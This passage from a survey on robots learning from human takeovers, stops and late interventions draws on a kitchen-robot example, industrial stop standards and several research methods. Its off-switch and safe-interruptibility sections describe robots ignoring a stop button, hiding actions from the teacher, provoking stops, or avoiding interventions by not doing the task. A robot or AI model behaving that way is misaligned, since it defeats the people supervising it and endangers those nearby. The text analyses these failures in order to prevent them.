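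Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at the toaster. Where the adaptation ends also seems to matter. In one comparison, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success at the whiteboard from 65% to 50%. The difference is only three trials in 20, but it makes sense, because a learner that puts the boundary too early learns from the hesitation, whereas putting it too late only loses a few good moves.

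Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as suggestions by adding a small bonus to whatever the teacher did. The robot then tries similar actions more often, but which ones it keeps still depends on the task's own reward. The bonus must not spread to earlier actions. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. In an ordinary learner, the action just before the takeover would gain 0.45 and the one before that 0.405. The robot would then learn to move the knife towards the edge because the teacher's rescue earns a bonus. The method prevents this by judging what happens after each action with a second value estimate that excludes bonuses.

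On a real two-armed robot, the method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while a method that combined copying with ordinary rewards never succeeded. The operator was in control for 18% of training with the first method and 25% with the second. In the kitchen, the reward would also have to penalise danger, or the robot might try the teacher's route to the drawer and then return to the edge because that way was quicker.

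### Returning control to the robot

In Ai and colleagues' system, the operator takes control by touching a grip and hands it back by letting go. The system waits 0.3 or 0.5 seconds after release, depending on the robot, so that a brief loss of contact doesn't end the takeover. The robot then has to make a new plan from its current position, because its policy plans several actions at a time. If the kitchen teacher steered the knife to the drawer and the robot then resumed its old plan, it would head back to the edge.

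Letting go is a convenient way to hand back control when the operator is paying attention, but the kitchen teacher might let go because the phone rang. A fault can also look like letting go. If the touch sensor in Ai and colleagues' system disconnects and the operator isn't using another control, the system returns control to the policy. A kitchen robot should hold still when the teacher lets go and resume only when they press "carry on". It should also stay still after a fault, unless it needs to put down something dangerous.

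The robot should check what has changed before it resumes. Another survey, also called *Physical AI* (2026), recommends comparing the robot's record of the task with the actual scene. If the teacher has already put away two plates, the robot shouldn't reach for them.

*Body and Soul* (2026) gives a detailed procedure in which an AI model, rather than a person, takes over from the policy. In one episode, the policy kept delivering a knife when it was instructed to deliver a peeler, so the model guided the gripper to the peeler and let the policy finish. Before handing back control, the model places the robot so that the target is visible and within reach, and keeps hold of anything in the gripper. It then repeats the instruction and checks shortly afterwards that the policy is making progress. A human teacher could make the same check by watching the robot's first few movements.

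The robot should also show who is in control. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that this must be clear before, during and after an intervention, including to other people affected by it. In the kitchen, a child would know from a light on the arm that the robot was about to move again. The robot shouldn't treat "carry on" as "good", or as a sign that the teacher will keep watching. A teacher who is going back to the sink should press "pause" as well.

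### Handing over to another teacher

The person who takes over may not be the one who continues the teaching. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what an operator needs to know at a handover. For a second teacher in the kitchen, this might mean:

- the current state: the arm is holding a hot pan
- the hazard: there is a knife near the edge of the counter
- the task: the robot is emptying the rack
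- the robot's limits: it has trouble seeing clear glass
- the available actions: the teacher can steer the arm or stop it
- the time left: the pan will start to slip in about a minute

A second teacher also needs to know about any pause and any moves the first teacher marked "not sure it's safe". The second teacher should watch a few attempts before supervising, as Korkmaz and Bıyık's participants did, to learn what to expect. Both teachers should confirm the handover, or each may assume the other is watching.

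The learner also needs to know who is teaching, because teachers' habits differ. When three of Ai and colleagues' operators taught a robot to hang up mugs, one was in control for 34.6% of the first round and the other two for about 16%. If the more active operator had replaced one of the others, the robot might have seemed to be getting worse even though only the teacher had changed.

Teachers can also correct the same problem in different ways. If one carries plates to the left of the kettle and the other to the right, a learner that averages their movements will steer into the kettle. Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *IIFL* with a simulated robot that could pass above or below an obstacle. Ordinary behavioural cloning, trained on 100 demonstrations that used both routes, got stuck where the routes split and failed in all 100 trials.

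Their method gives every action an energy *E*, which is low for actions that match what the teachers did. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(−*E*), so both routes can be likely and the path between them unlikely. With corrections during training, the robot reached the goal in every trial. The researchers also tested a simulated fleet of 100 robots on stacking cubes, with ten simulated supervisors that followed four different expert policies. The fleet completed 26.7 tasks on average with this method and 7.0 with a similar method that predicts a single action.

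This works when all the teachers' methods are good, as Datta and colleagues assume. If one teacher put knives in the drawer and the other left them on the counter, the robot would keep both habits. The robot should show the teachers where they disagree and, if someone could get hurt, follow the more cautious one until they agree.

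## Stopping the robot

A teacher who has no time to take over, or doesn't know a better movement, can press "stop". Factory safety rules specify much of how a stop button should behave, but not what a robot should learn from a stop, which is harder to decide.

### Stop controls on machines

The international standard for emergency stops is *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization. It requires that a person be able to trigger the emergency stop with a single action. The stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protection such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. The machine must then stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets the control, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

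Stopping must not create a new hazard. According to the standard, some equipment may have to keep working after the stop, such as a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place. For the same reason, a kitchen robot should keep its grip on a knife when its arm stops. The designer must also make sure that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the button. The emergency stop can't replace guards and other safeguards, because someone has to notice the danger before pressing it.

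The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027. It covers an emergency stop, a normal stop that cuts power to the motors, and an operational stop that doesn't. For factory robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, also has clauses on protective stops and enabling functions. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, summarises what the second part of ISO 10218 requires these functions to achieve.

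| Control | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | A person uses the ordinary stop control | The machine comes to a complete stop and its motors lose power |
| Operational stop | The work requires a stop with the power on | The motors keep their power, and the control system checks that the machine stays stopped |
| Protective stop | A protective device, such as a sensor that detects people | The hazardous functions assigned to that device end |
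| Emergency stop | A single action by a person | All hazardous functions end |
| Enabling switch | The person lets go of it | The robot makes a protective stop |

The "hold still" setting on the kitchen handset is closest to an operational stop, because the arm may need power to keep a hot pan level. Under the regulation, the machine also must not let anything it is holding fall or fly out. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. A second adult in the kitchen could therefore stop the arm while the teacher was steering it. A failed wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, so the arm shouldn't just carry on when the handset's battery dies.

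The maker of a kitchen robot may not have to follow all of these rules. ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that admit only working adults. Standards New Zealand's summary of the standard's scope, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists consumer products among the exclusions. The Machinery Regulation exempts some household appliances covered by other EU rules on electrical and radio equipment. But the American National Standards Institute's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that designers can apply the same safety principles to robots outside the standard's scope.

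### Moving only while someone holds the switch

Teaching an industrial robot by hand can bring a person within reach of the arm. An enabling switch protects them by letting the robot move only while they hold the switch. If they drop the handset, faint or walk away, the arm stops.

The European Union requires a similar arrangement when a machine has to run with a guard removed or a protective device switched off. Hazardous functions may then operate only while someone keeps acting on the control (known as hold-to-run), and only in reduced-risk conditions. If the designer can't meet all the requirements for this mode, the machine needs other protection to make the work area safe.

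The robot's speed also affects how long the teacher has to stop it. According to ANSI, the robot standard covers an automatic mode, a manual mode at reduced speed and a manual mode at high speed. The operator chooses between them with a selector that locks in each position, or with another method that restricts access, such as a code. IBF Solutions gives the upper limit for reduced speed as 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, a gripper half a metre from the teacher's elbow takes two seconds to reach it. At one metre per second it takes half a second, which leaves very little time to let go of a switch.

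An enabling switch stops the robot if the switch's signal is missing, whereas with the kitchen handset the arm keeps moving if the teacher does nothing. An enabling switch is therefore a good choice while the teacher is guiding the arm at close range, but it is no use once they are at the sink, because they can't hold the switch while washing a pan.

### Rules for machines that learn and people who supervise them

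The Machinery Regulation sets some requirements for machines whose behaviour changes. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Under rules like these, the kitchen robot could learn a quicker route to the drawer, but it couldn't learn to raise its own speed limit or ignore the sensor that detects a child.

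Further rules apply to autonomous mobile machinery, which could include a robot that drives itself around a warehouse. Such a machine carries out its essential safety functions without constant operator interaction. Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts from a distance and give a few commands, which are to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The function may allow these commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Taken literally, this requirement also covers the remote stop, so a supervisor whose camera failed would have to rely on the machine's other ways of stopping.

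The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing. It must also alert them to any dangerous or unforeseen situation, present or impending, that requires them to intervene. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

This last rule concerns the supervisory function, not whether the supervisor is watching. The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor may do other things between alerts. But if a pause button switched off the whole supervisory function, the machine would have to stop. The control system must also carry out the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor has ordered the movement, so a "start" command can't override a sensor that has detected a child.

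### What a learner can infer from a stop

Once the arm is still, the learner has to work out why the teacher pressed the button. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a stop as a choice to switch the robot off rather than do nothing. Each option corresponds to a trajectory, or a whole course of movement. Doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory the robot was going to follow, and switching off corresponds to the movement so far, followed by staying still for the remaining time.

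Their model covers many kinds of feedback. If *C* is the set of options the person had, and *ψ*(*c*) is the trajectory that corresponds to option *c*, the probability that the person chooses *c* is:

e^(*β* × *R*(*ψ*(*c*))) / (the sum of e^(*β* × *R*(*ψ*(*c*′))) over every option *c*′ in *C*)

*R* and *β* have the same meaning as in the models of comparisons, and *β* = 0 means that the person chooses at random. With only two options, the probability of a stop is:

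e^(*β* × *R*(stop)) / (e^(*β* × *R*(stop)) + e^(*β* × *R*(continue)))

Suppose the arm is carrying the bread knife past the teacher, *β* is 1 and stopping is worth 0. The learner considers two possibilities equally likely. Continuing may be worth −5 because the blade will pass too close, or +1 because the knife will reach the drawer safely. The probability of a stop is:

- if continuing is worth −5: 1 / (1 + e^(−5)) = 0.993
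- if continuing is worth +1: 1 / (1 + e) = 0.269

By Bayes' rule, a stop raises the probability of danger from 0.5 to 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.269) = 0.79.

People also stop a robot because the phone rings or the noise is annoying. Suppose that half the time, something unrelated would have made the teacher press the button anyway. The probability of a stop is then 0.997 when there is danger and 0.634 when there isn't, so a stop raises the probability of danger only to 0.61. If the teacher were asked for the reason afterwards, as with a takeover, the learner would not have to guess it.

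Jeon and colleagues also give a stricter version of the model that assumes the person always chooses the better option. A stop then proves that staying still was at least as good as continuing, so the learner rules out +1. If the teacher pressed the button by accident, no later evidence could restore the correct answer. The version with a modest *β* is safer because it allows for mistakes.

In the model, the lack of a stop is also evidence. If the teacher lets the arm continue, the probability of danger falls from 0.5 to 0.01. As with any other silence, a fall this large is justified only if the teacher was watching. If there was an even chance that they were at the sink and not watching, the probability should fall only to 0.37.

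Emergency stops fit the model less well than ordinary ones. The model assumes that people compare what will happen if they stop the robot with what will happen if they don't, but under ISO 13850, designers should make that comparison unnecessary. The difference matters when stopping has a downside. Suppose it would leave a hot pan hanging over the counter, an outcome worth −2. Under the model, a press then implies that the teacher expected something worse, so the probability of danger rises to 0.95. But a startled teacher who hit the button by reflex expected nothing in particular. For emergency stops, the learner should therefore leave the downside of stopping out of its calculation.

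### The off-switch game

The choice between "off" and doing nothing comes from the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, the robot has one possible action, and a person can either let it go ahead or switch it off. They used the game to study whether the robot has any reason to leave the switch working.

The robot could ignore the button and continue, switch itself off, or leave the decision to the teacher. In the knife example, if the movement is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, ignoring the button is worth (−5 + 1)/2 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Leaving the decision to the teacher is worth 0.35, because the teacher nearly always stops the dangerous movement and usually allows the safe one.

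| Probability of danger, in the robot's estimate | Ignore the button | Switch itself off | Leave it to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2% | 0.88 | 0 | 0.72 |

A robot that is almost certain it's safe does better, by its own estimate, if it ignores the button, because the teacher sometimes stops it for no good reason. With these numbers, this happens when the robot's estimated probability of danger falls below about 5%. That estimate may be wrong, and a robot that has misread a few silences could easily be too confident. This is a good reason to build the stop so that the robot can't disable it, however it values being stopped.

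The teacher's decision can help only if the teacher is there to make it. When the chance of danger is 50%, the robot does better to switch itself off if it estimates more than about a 15% chance that nobody is watching.

### Stopping when the teacher could have steered

A teacher who presses "stop" may also have had a joystick. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback a meta-choice, and point out that this choice is itself informative. If the teacher could have steered the knife but stopped the arm instead, perhaps there was nowhere better to steer it.

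In this model, the person first chooses a kind of feedback and then what feedback of that kind to give, such as which way to push the joystick. The probability of choosing a kind is proportional to e^(*β*₀ × the average reward it leads to). *β*₀ measures how well the person chooses between kinds of feedback, and it can differ from the *β* for how well they steer.

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned that its current route with the knife is bad, but not whether another route would be fine or every route is currently dangerous, perhaps because a child is running around. Stopping is worth 0. Steering is worth −3 if every route is dangerous and +2 if another route is fine. With *β*₀ = 1, a stop raises the probability that every route is dangerous from 0.5 to 0.89.

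But if the teacher was across the room and could reach only a stop button on the wall, they would have pressed it either way, and the probability should stay at 0.5. A learner that assumes the joystick was available will still arrive at 0.89, and it may give up carrying knives when it only had to change its route. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that the learner doesn't observe the set of options, so it may get the set wrong and infer a worse reward.

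A test of this idea used a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava. A simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, the person usually switched the robot off, and a learner that took this meta-choice into account became more certain that lava was bad. When the person chose a correction instead, the learner became more certain that the goal mattered. In both cases, this learner chose better paths on new grids than one that ignored the meta-choice, and its advantage grew as *β*₀ rose.

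In another test, the simulated person chose between kinds of feedback at random, but the learner assumed the choices were careful. The learner's beliefs moved far from what the evidence supported, and its own choices were much worse. When the person did choose with at least moderate care, an inaccurate *β*₀ did little harm. Jeon and colleagues conclude that if people turn out to be bad at the meta-choice, it is safer for the learner to ignore it.

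These simulated people followed the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, so the results don't show how real teachers choose. In an emergency, a teacher will probably hit whichever control is closest. The kitchen robot should record which controls were within reach when the teacher stopped it. If it can't tell, it should conclude nothing from the teacher not steering.

### A lander that never lands

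A stop doesn't show what the teacher wanted instead, so a robot that only tries to avoid stops can succeed by not doing the job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the moon. A supervisor program stopped the craft whenever it descended too quickly near the ground. The craft learned to stay away from the ground when it was trained with RLIF, an earlier method that gives a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise. Similarly, a kitchen robot could avoid stops by never picking up a knife.

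Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. All possible policies form a many-sided shape, and those with the fewest stops make up one face. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, that face shrinks to a single point, and avoiding stops is enough to learn the task. But if the supervisor stops only one bad action, the face is large and includes many useless policies along with the good ones.

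No fixed rule can reliably pick the right policy from a large face. Whichever policy the rule picks, there is provably some reward under which another policy on the same face would be better, so the learner needs information from another source.

Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, gets it from the policy the robot had before the stops began, which it may have learned by copying demonstrations. RIFT looks for a policy *π* that maximises the discounted total, over all time steps, of:

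−*φ*(*s*, *a*) − *ω* × *D*(*π*, *π*₀)

Here *φ* is the probability of a stop, *π*₀ is the earlier policy, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' choices differ in that state. The weight *ω* is small (0.001 in the landing task), so avoiding stops comes first, and the earlier policy is used to choose among the remaining options.

Suppose the earlier policy puts a knife in the drawer 60% of the time, on the edge of the counter 30% of the time and in the rack 10% of the time. The teacher stops every attempt to use the edge. If *ω* is very small, RIFT removes that option and keeps the others in their old proportions, so the drawer's share becomes 60/70, or 86%. RLIF rewards the drawer and the rack equally and favours variety when rewards are equal, so it would choose each half the time.

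The researchers tested both methods on the landing task with simulated supervisors that made various mistakes.

| Supervisor | Successful landings, RLIF | Successful landings, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the craft immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Stops it 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the moments that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Makes a needless stop in about 90% of attempts | 67% | 91% |
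| Makes a needless stop in about 99% of attempts | 59% | 61% |

RIFT copes better with missed stops, which only weaken the signal, than with needless ones, which end the attempt before the learner can see what would have happened next. A teacher who worries about stopping the robot too late therefore has more reason to worry about injury, for instance from a knife the robot is holding, than about the learning.

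RIFT needs an earlier policy that contains some knowledge of the task. A policy that had learned only to avoid stops landed the craft nearly half the time, and RIFT didn't meaningfully change that. RIFT also can't learn about a danger that neither the stops nor the earlier policy covers. When the supervisor reacted only to the craft's horizontal movement, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground. If the kitchen teacher stops the robot for handling knives carelessly but never sees it handle a hot pan, avoiding stops won't make it careful with pans.

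All the supervisors in these tests were programs, because it is hard to control exactly when a person intervenes. Tests with people were left for later. The comparison is good evidence that avoiding stops is not enough for a robot to learn a task, but weaker evidence of how much RIFT would help with a real teacher, whose mistakes are likely to be less regular than a fixed delay.

### No reason to seek or avoid a stop

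If the kitchen robot learns that stops are bad, it might learn to work where the teacher can't see it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong argue that learning should give a robot no reason to prevent or seek interruptions, a property they call safe interruptibility. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, already has this property under certain conditions. Q-learning values an action by the best the robot could do next, so an action doesn't lose value because somebody then interrupts the robot.

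A small bookkeeping mistake can break this property. Suppose the robot takes a step and expects a future total of *V* from its new position. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step is worth its immediate reward plus 0.9*V*. If the teacher presses "stop" at that moment and the learner records the attempt as over, the learner leaves the 0.9*V* out of the step's value.

| Future total the robot expects | Value of the future if the stop counts as the end | Value of the future if it counts as a break | What the first method teaches |
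|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | 0 | +7.2 | To avoid stops |
| −8 | 0 | −7.2 | To seek stops |

A negative total reward is common in practice. If the reward is −1 for every step, as in Amin and colleagues' work on folding laundry, a robot far from finishing would improve its score by getting the teacher to stop it, which it could do by waving a knife.

Pronovost and colleagues saw the effect in the landing task. When they removed the penalty for stops but recorded each stop as the end of the attempt, the policy still changed to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Their remedy is to count the stop as a break, which ends the attempt but still has the learner include the value of the position the craft had reached.

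Safe interruptibility seems to conflict with learning from stops. If stops don't affect the policy, the robot will keep swinging the knife past the teacher's elbow. But if the robot loses a point for each stop, it has an incentive to keep the teacher from pressing the button as well as to avoid the dangerous movement. The simulated lander could influence its supervisor only by flying differently, but a kitchen robot can choose to work behind an open cupboard door, where the teacher can't see it.

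Recording the stop separately from the reward eases the conflict. As in Jeon and colleagues' model, the learner treats the press as evidence about the movement and lowers its estimate of what that movement is worth, without adding a penalty for the press itself. Suppose swinging the knife saves a second, worth 1, and the teacher stops the swing whenever they see it. If the press carries a penalty of 10, the swing is worth −9 when the teacher is watching and +1 when they aren't. If the learner instead concludes that the swing itself is worth −9, the value is the same whether or not the teacher is watching, so the learner gains nothing by hiding the swing. Parisi and colleagues' reward model works the same way when it applies the teacher's earlier judgements to unwatched actions.

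The record for each stop can follow the one for a takeover, but it should also note which other controls the teacher could reach and mark the arm's stopping position as a break, not as the robot's own choice. If the teacher gives "danger" as the reason, the learner lowers its estimate for the planned movement, but if the reason is "phone", it changes nothing. As after a takeover, the robot should make a new plan before it moves again.

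The Machinery Regulation also requires machines with software that performs safety functions to be able to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. This data is only for showing the authorities, on request, that the machine complies with the rules, so a manufacturer would need a separate record for training.

Even with separate records, a robot can still have a reason to avoid a stop. A robot that plans ahead may predict that the teacher is about to press the button, and if it wrongly believes its plan is safe, it will expect the stop to make the outcome worse. This is the 2% case in the off-switch game. The learner should therefore have no control over the stop circuit, and its planner should not be able to choose a route because that route keeps the arm out of the teacher's sight.

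## Teaching while busy with another task

A stop button doesn't help a teacher who hasn't noticed that the robot is moving a knife dangerously. Teachers who divide their attention between the robot and another task miss some of the robot's actions, so it gets no feedback on them. They also notice some mistakes late, and take over only after the robot has been doing the wrong thing for several seconds.

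Faulkner and colleagues describe missed feedback in a scene much like the kitchen example. A person watches a robot put away four cups and gives feedback on each, then turns to the sink and misses its first attempt at a plate. A minute later, the teacher could hear a scrape, turn round and grab the joystick when the plate is already sliding off the shelf, which would be a late takeover. The robot can prevent some missed feedback by calling the teacher over, but to learn from a late takeover it has to allow for the delay.

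### Calling the teacher over

AMPS keeps a robot to approved actions while nobody is watching, but leaves the teacher to decide when to watch. In Active AMPS, which Faulkner and colleagues published in 2019, the robot asks for attention. It does so only if both of these conditions hold:

- No action in the present situation has net approval. For each action, the robot subtracts the number of "bad" marks from the number of "good" ones. If the result is at least *δ* for any action, it carries on without asking. The researchers set *δ* to 1, so a single "good" can be enough.
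- The robot has taken at least *t* actions since its last request.

The paper's pseudocode reverses the first condition, but the text states it correctly. The robot's requests tapered off as approvals accumulated, as the text implies they should.

The researchers first tried the rule in simulation, with a robot that sorted four cups of two colours into two boxes. A program that always judged correctly acted as the teacher. With *t* = 2, the robot could call at most once every three actions. Over 100 rounds of sorting, a robot that called at every opportunity had the teacher's attention for 185 actions on average, while a robot using Active AMPS had it for 19 and still collected 11% more reward. One likely reason is that the robot experiments whenever the teacher is there, so unnecessary calls make it experiment more than it needs to.

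Twelve people then taught a real robot the same task while copying lists of eight-letter words by hand. The copying table faced away from the robot, but people could glance round. Each person did three rounds of 12 robot actions, and each action took about a minute. In one round, people chose when to watch. After each action they saw, they pressed a button to stay for another or to leave. In the other two rounds, the robot called them over, either at regular intervals or according to Active AMPS.

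| Who decided when the teacher watched | Words copied | Actions that received feedback | Annoyance (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 77 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| The robot, at regular intervals | 120 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| The robot, using Active AMPS | 136 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

People copied 59 more words with Active AMPS than when they decided for themselves when to look. Regular calls alone produced almost three-quarters of that gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from not having to make that decision. The differences in annoyance were not statistically significant.

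The researchers also continued each robot's training in simulation, without further feedback, and found no significant difference in learning. This is only weak evidence that less feedback does no harm, because twelve actions give the methods little time to diverge.

The study can't show whether people can safely turn their backs on a robot, since the robot handled only cups and nobody had to respond to an emergency. Its method of checking that the teacher was present would be useful in a kitchen, though. After a call, the robot didn't move until an overhead camera detected the participant's red jacket in front of the table, so an unanswered call left the robot waiting. But it checked only before each action, so it wouldn't have detected a teacher walking away halfway through one.

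### Missing feedback and danger are different things

Active AMPS calls the teacher where marks are missing, which may not be where somebody could get hurt. Suppose the kitchen teacher has approved putting cups on the shelf but has never seen the robot handle anything else. With *t* = 2 and one action per item, the robot works through the rack like this:

| Item | Does any action have net approval? | Can the robot call yet? | What it does |
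|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Yes | Yes | Puts it on the shelf without calling |
| Wooden spoon | No | Yes | Calls the teacher |
| Bread knife | No | No, it has only just called | Picks a place by itself |
| Saucepan | No | No, it needs one more action | Picks a place by itself |
| Colander | No | Yes | Calls the teacher |

The teacher walks over twice, for a spoon and a colander, and never sees the knife. A shorter interval would help, but the teacher would get less washing-up done.

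A mistaken "good" can also stop the robot from calling the teacher. The researchers' robot assumed that the teacher was right 90% of the time, so a dangerous move would have a one-in-ten chance of earning a "good". With *δ* = 1, nothing would then prompt the robot to call the teacher about that situation again. Under the policy-shaping formula, setting *δ* to 2 would raise the estimated probability that an approved move is right from 90% to almost 99%, but the teacher would have to come more often.

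An approval may also go out of date. If the robot's description of the situation covers only the rack and the cupboards, the route to the knife drawer stays approved even when a child is standing beside the drawer. The robot therefore needs to be able to call the teacher about a risk, regardless of what marks it has or how recently it last called.

### Why late takeovers teach the wrong lesson

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path and heads for a tree. If the teacher takes the controls just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment but not how to stay on the path.

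In their model, a distracted teacher is one who tolerates more accumulated error. The teacher takes over at time *t* if:

*c*\*(*s*ₜ₋w, *a*ₜ₋w) + … + *c*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) > *α*

Here *c*\* is the cost the teacher would assign to each action, *w* is how many steps back they consider, and *α* is their tolerance. Suppose the kitchen robot carries a knife towards the edge of the counter instead of the drawer, and each step adds 0.2 to the cost. A teacher with *α* = 1 takes over on the sixth step, and one with *α* = 3 takes over on the sixteenth. A sudden error with a cost of 4 would make either teacher react at once.

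That last prediction is doubtful for someone at the sink, who may miss even a sudden error. The model better describes a teacher who half-watches, or who notices the robot drifting and waits to see whether it recovers. Zhu and colleagues observed both kinds of delay in their experiments. A learner might benefit from distinguishing them, because a teacher who waited had seen the mistake and judged it tolerable for the time being.

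### Asking the teacher how late they were

People are poor at estimating a delay in steps or seconds, so Zhu and colleagues asked teachers to rate the delay on a four-point scale. The teacher can give the rating right after the takeover or after the session.

| Rating | What had happened when the teacher took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly |
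| 2 | It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps |
| 3 | It was about to fail unless somebody acted immediately |
| 4 | It had already crashed, or the teacher could no longer prevent the failure |

The learner uses these ratings as values of *α* to compare stretches of behaviour. If the teacher took over with a tolerance of 3, the cost of the preceding stretch must have exceeded 3. If they let another stretch pass with a tolerance of 2, its cost was at most 2, so the first stretch was worse. But a stretch that passed with a tolerance of 3 could have any cost up to 3. The learner doesn't compare that stretch with one that prompted a takeover at 1, because either could be worse. It therefore gets less information from a distracted teacher's silence than from an attentive teacher's.

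The learner uses these comparisons to estimate a cost for each action, with the same kind of formula as for choices between two motions. To keep the estimates realistic, it also adds random noise to the teacher's own actions and trains the cost to match the size of the noise. It then trains the final policy to copy the teacher where the teacher was in control and to keep the estimated cost low everywhere. The researchers call the method Learning from Delayed Interventions, or LfDI.

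In one test, human experts supervised a simulated car on a four-lane highway. A run ended early if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Share of runs that ended early | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 928 |
| LfDI with noisy ratings | 0.58 | 706 |
| HG-DAgger, which copies the takeovers | 0.85 | 510 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 130 |

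For the noisy version, the researchers replaced the experts' own ratings with the tolerance they had asked the experts to aim for. The gap between 0.34 and 0.58 suggests that asking teachers how late they really were is worthwhile. But the ratings were not enough by themselves, since 99% of runs ended early when the researchers left out the training with noisy actions.

LfDI's advantage was smaller on two other roads. At a roundabout, 24% of its runs ended early, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, the figures were 40% and 45%. The highway data included more than 2,200 takeovers, the most in any of the experiments, which gave LfDI more to learn from.

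### When unpunished behaviour counts as good

Expert Intervention Learning, which treats driving as good enough if the expert doesn't intervene, produced the fastest car and the shortest trips in the highway test. Zhu and colleagues explain that when the expert takes over late, the method underestimates how bad dangerous driving is.

Suppose the kitchen robot, carrying a knife, turns away from the drawer at step 1 and reaches the edge of the counter at step 20, when the teacher takes over. A learner that marks only the last five steps as bad labels steps 1 to 15 as good, including the turn away from the drawer. Marking the last 30 steps as bad would include that turn, but also the earlier steps in which the robot safely lifted the knife out of the rack.

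The researchers found that both approaches performed poorly. For the comparison, they therefore counted behaviour as good only if it came more than 30 steps before a takeover, but the car still failed every time. A longer window can't solve the problem because the steps before a late takeover include both good and bad actions, and some equally bad actions never lead to a takeover.

To measure the effect of delay by itself, they trained HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of takeovers for a simulated humanoid. A program acted as the expert because the humanoid would have been too hard for a person to control. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. The humanoid's runs ended early about three times as often after training with long delays as with short ones. Delay therefore reduces performance even when a learner ignores silence and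 copies only the takeovers.

These experiments are good evidence that a learner should allow for late feedback, but much weaker evidence about a teacher who is washing up, because the experts had no second task. The researchers asked the experts to become more tolerant as the car improved, assuming that people relax around a better robot, which may be wrong. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite an earlier study of their own in which people corrected a robot sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when it seemed more competent.

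LfDI also can't undo harm if a person takes over too late to prevent it. A rating of 4 may mean that the robot has already crashed, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when a robot is handling a knife near a child. Even after training, the car failed in a third of its highway runs.

The method offers one way to learn during a teaching pause. The researchers let the car drive unsupervised and automatically gave each failure a rating of 4. Including these runs reduced the share of runs that ended early from 0.50 to 0.34. A kitchen robot could rate a dropped plate the same way if its sensors detected the fall. A knife left on the edge of the counter wouldn't trigger a rating, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

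### Getting the teacher there in time

The timing of a correction can be useful evidence if the teacher is paying attention. Wang and colleagues found that a robot could work out sooner where a person wanted to move its gripper by using both the timing and the initial direction of the correction. But if the kitchen teacher turned round only because a pan boiled over, the timing depends more on when the pan boiled over than on what the robot was doing.

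Showing the robot's plan before it moves can reduce delays. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), an operator wearing a headset sees coloured spheres along the gripper's planned path and can take over before a wrong movement begins. This could help a teacher who is watching but slow to react, though not one who is looking away, for example into a sink.

The robot could also call for help before it fails. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier takeovers are always better, using a simulated robot that had to open a drawer and handle an object in an unfamiliar position. With the same amount of expert data, the trained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over at the start and 78% when the expert waited until step 80. An expert who takes over too early spends much of the demonstration on movements the robot can already make, while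 one who takes over too late can miss the part the robot needs to learn.

Their robot calls when its internal representation of the scene looks too unlike those from successful demonstrations. After each takeover, it multiplies its threshold for calling by e^(−*βy*), where *β* sets the size of the change. The value of *y* depends on what the expert did first:

- If the expert had to reverse the robot's last movement, *y* is 1. The threshold falls, and the robot calls earlier next time.
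- If the expert did what the robot would have done anyway, *y* is −1, and the robot calls later next time.
- Otherwise *y* is 0, and the threshold stays the same.

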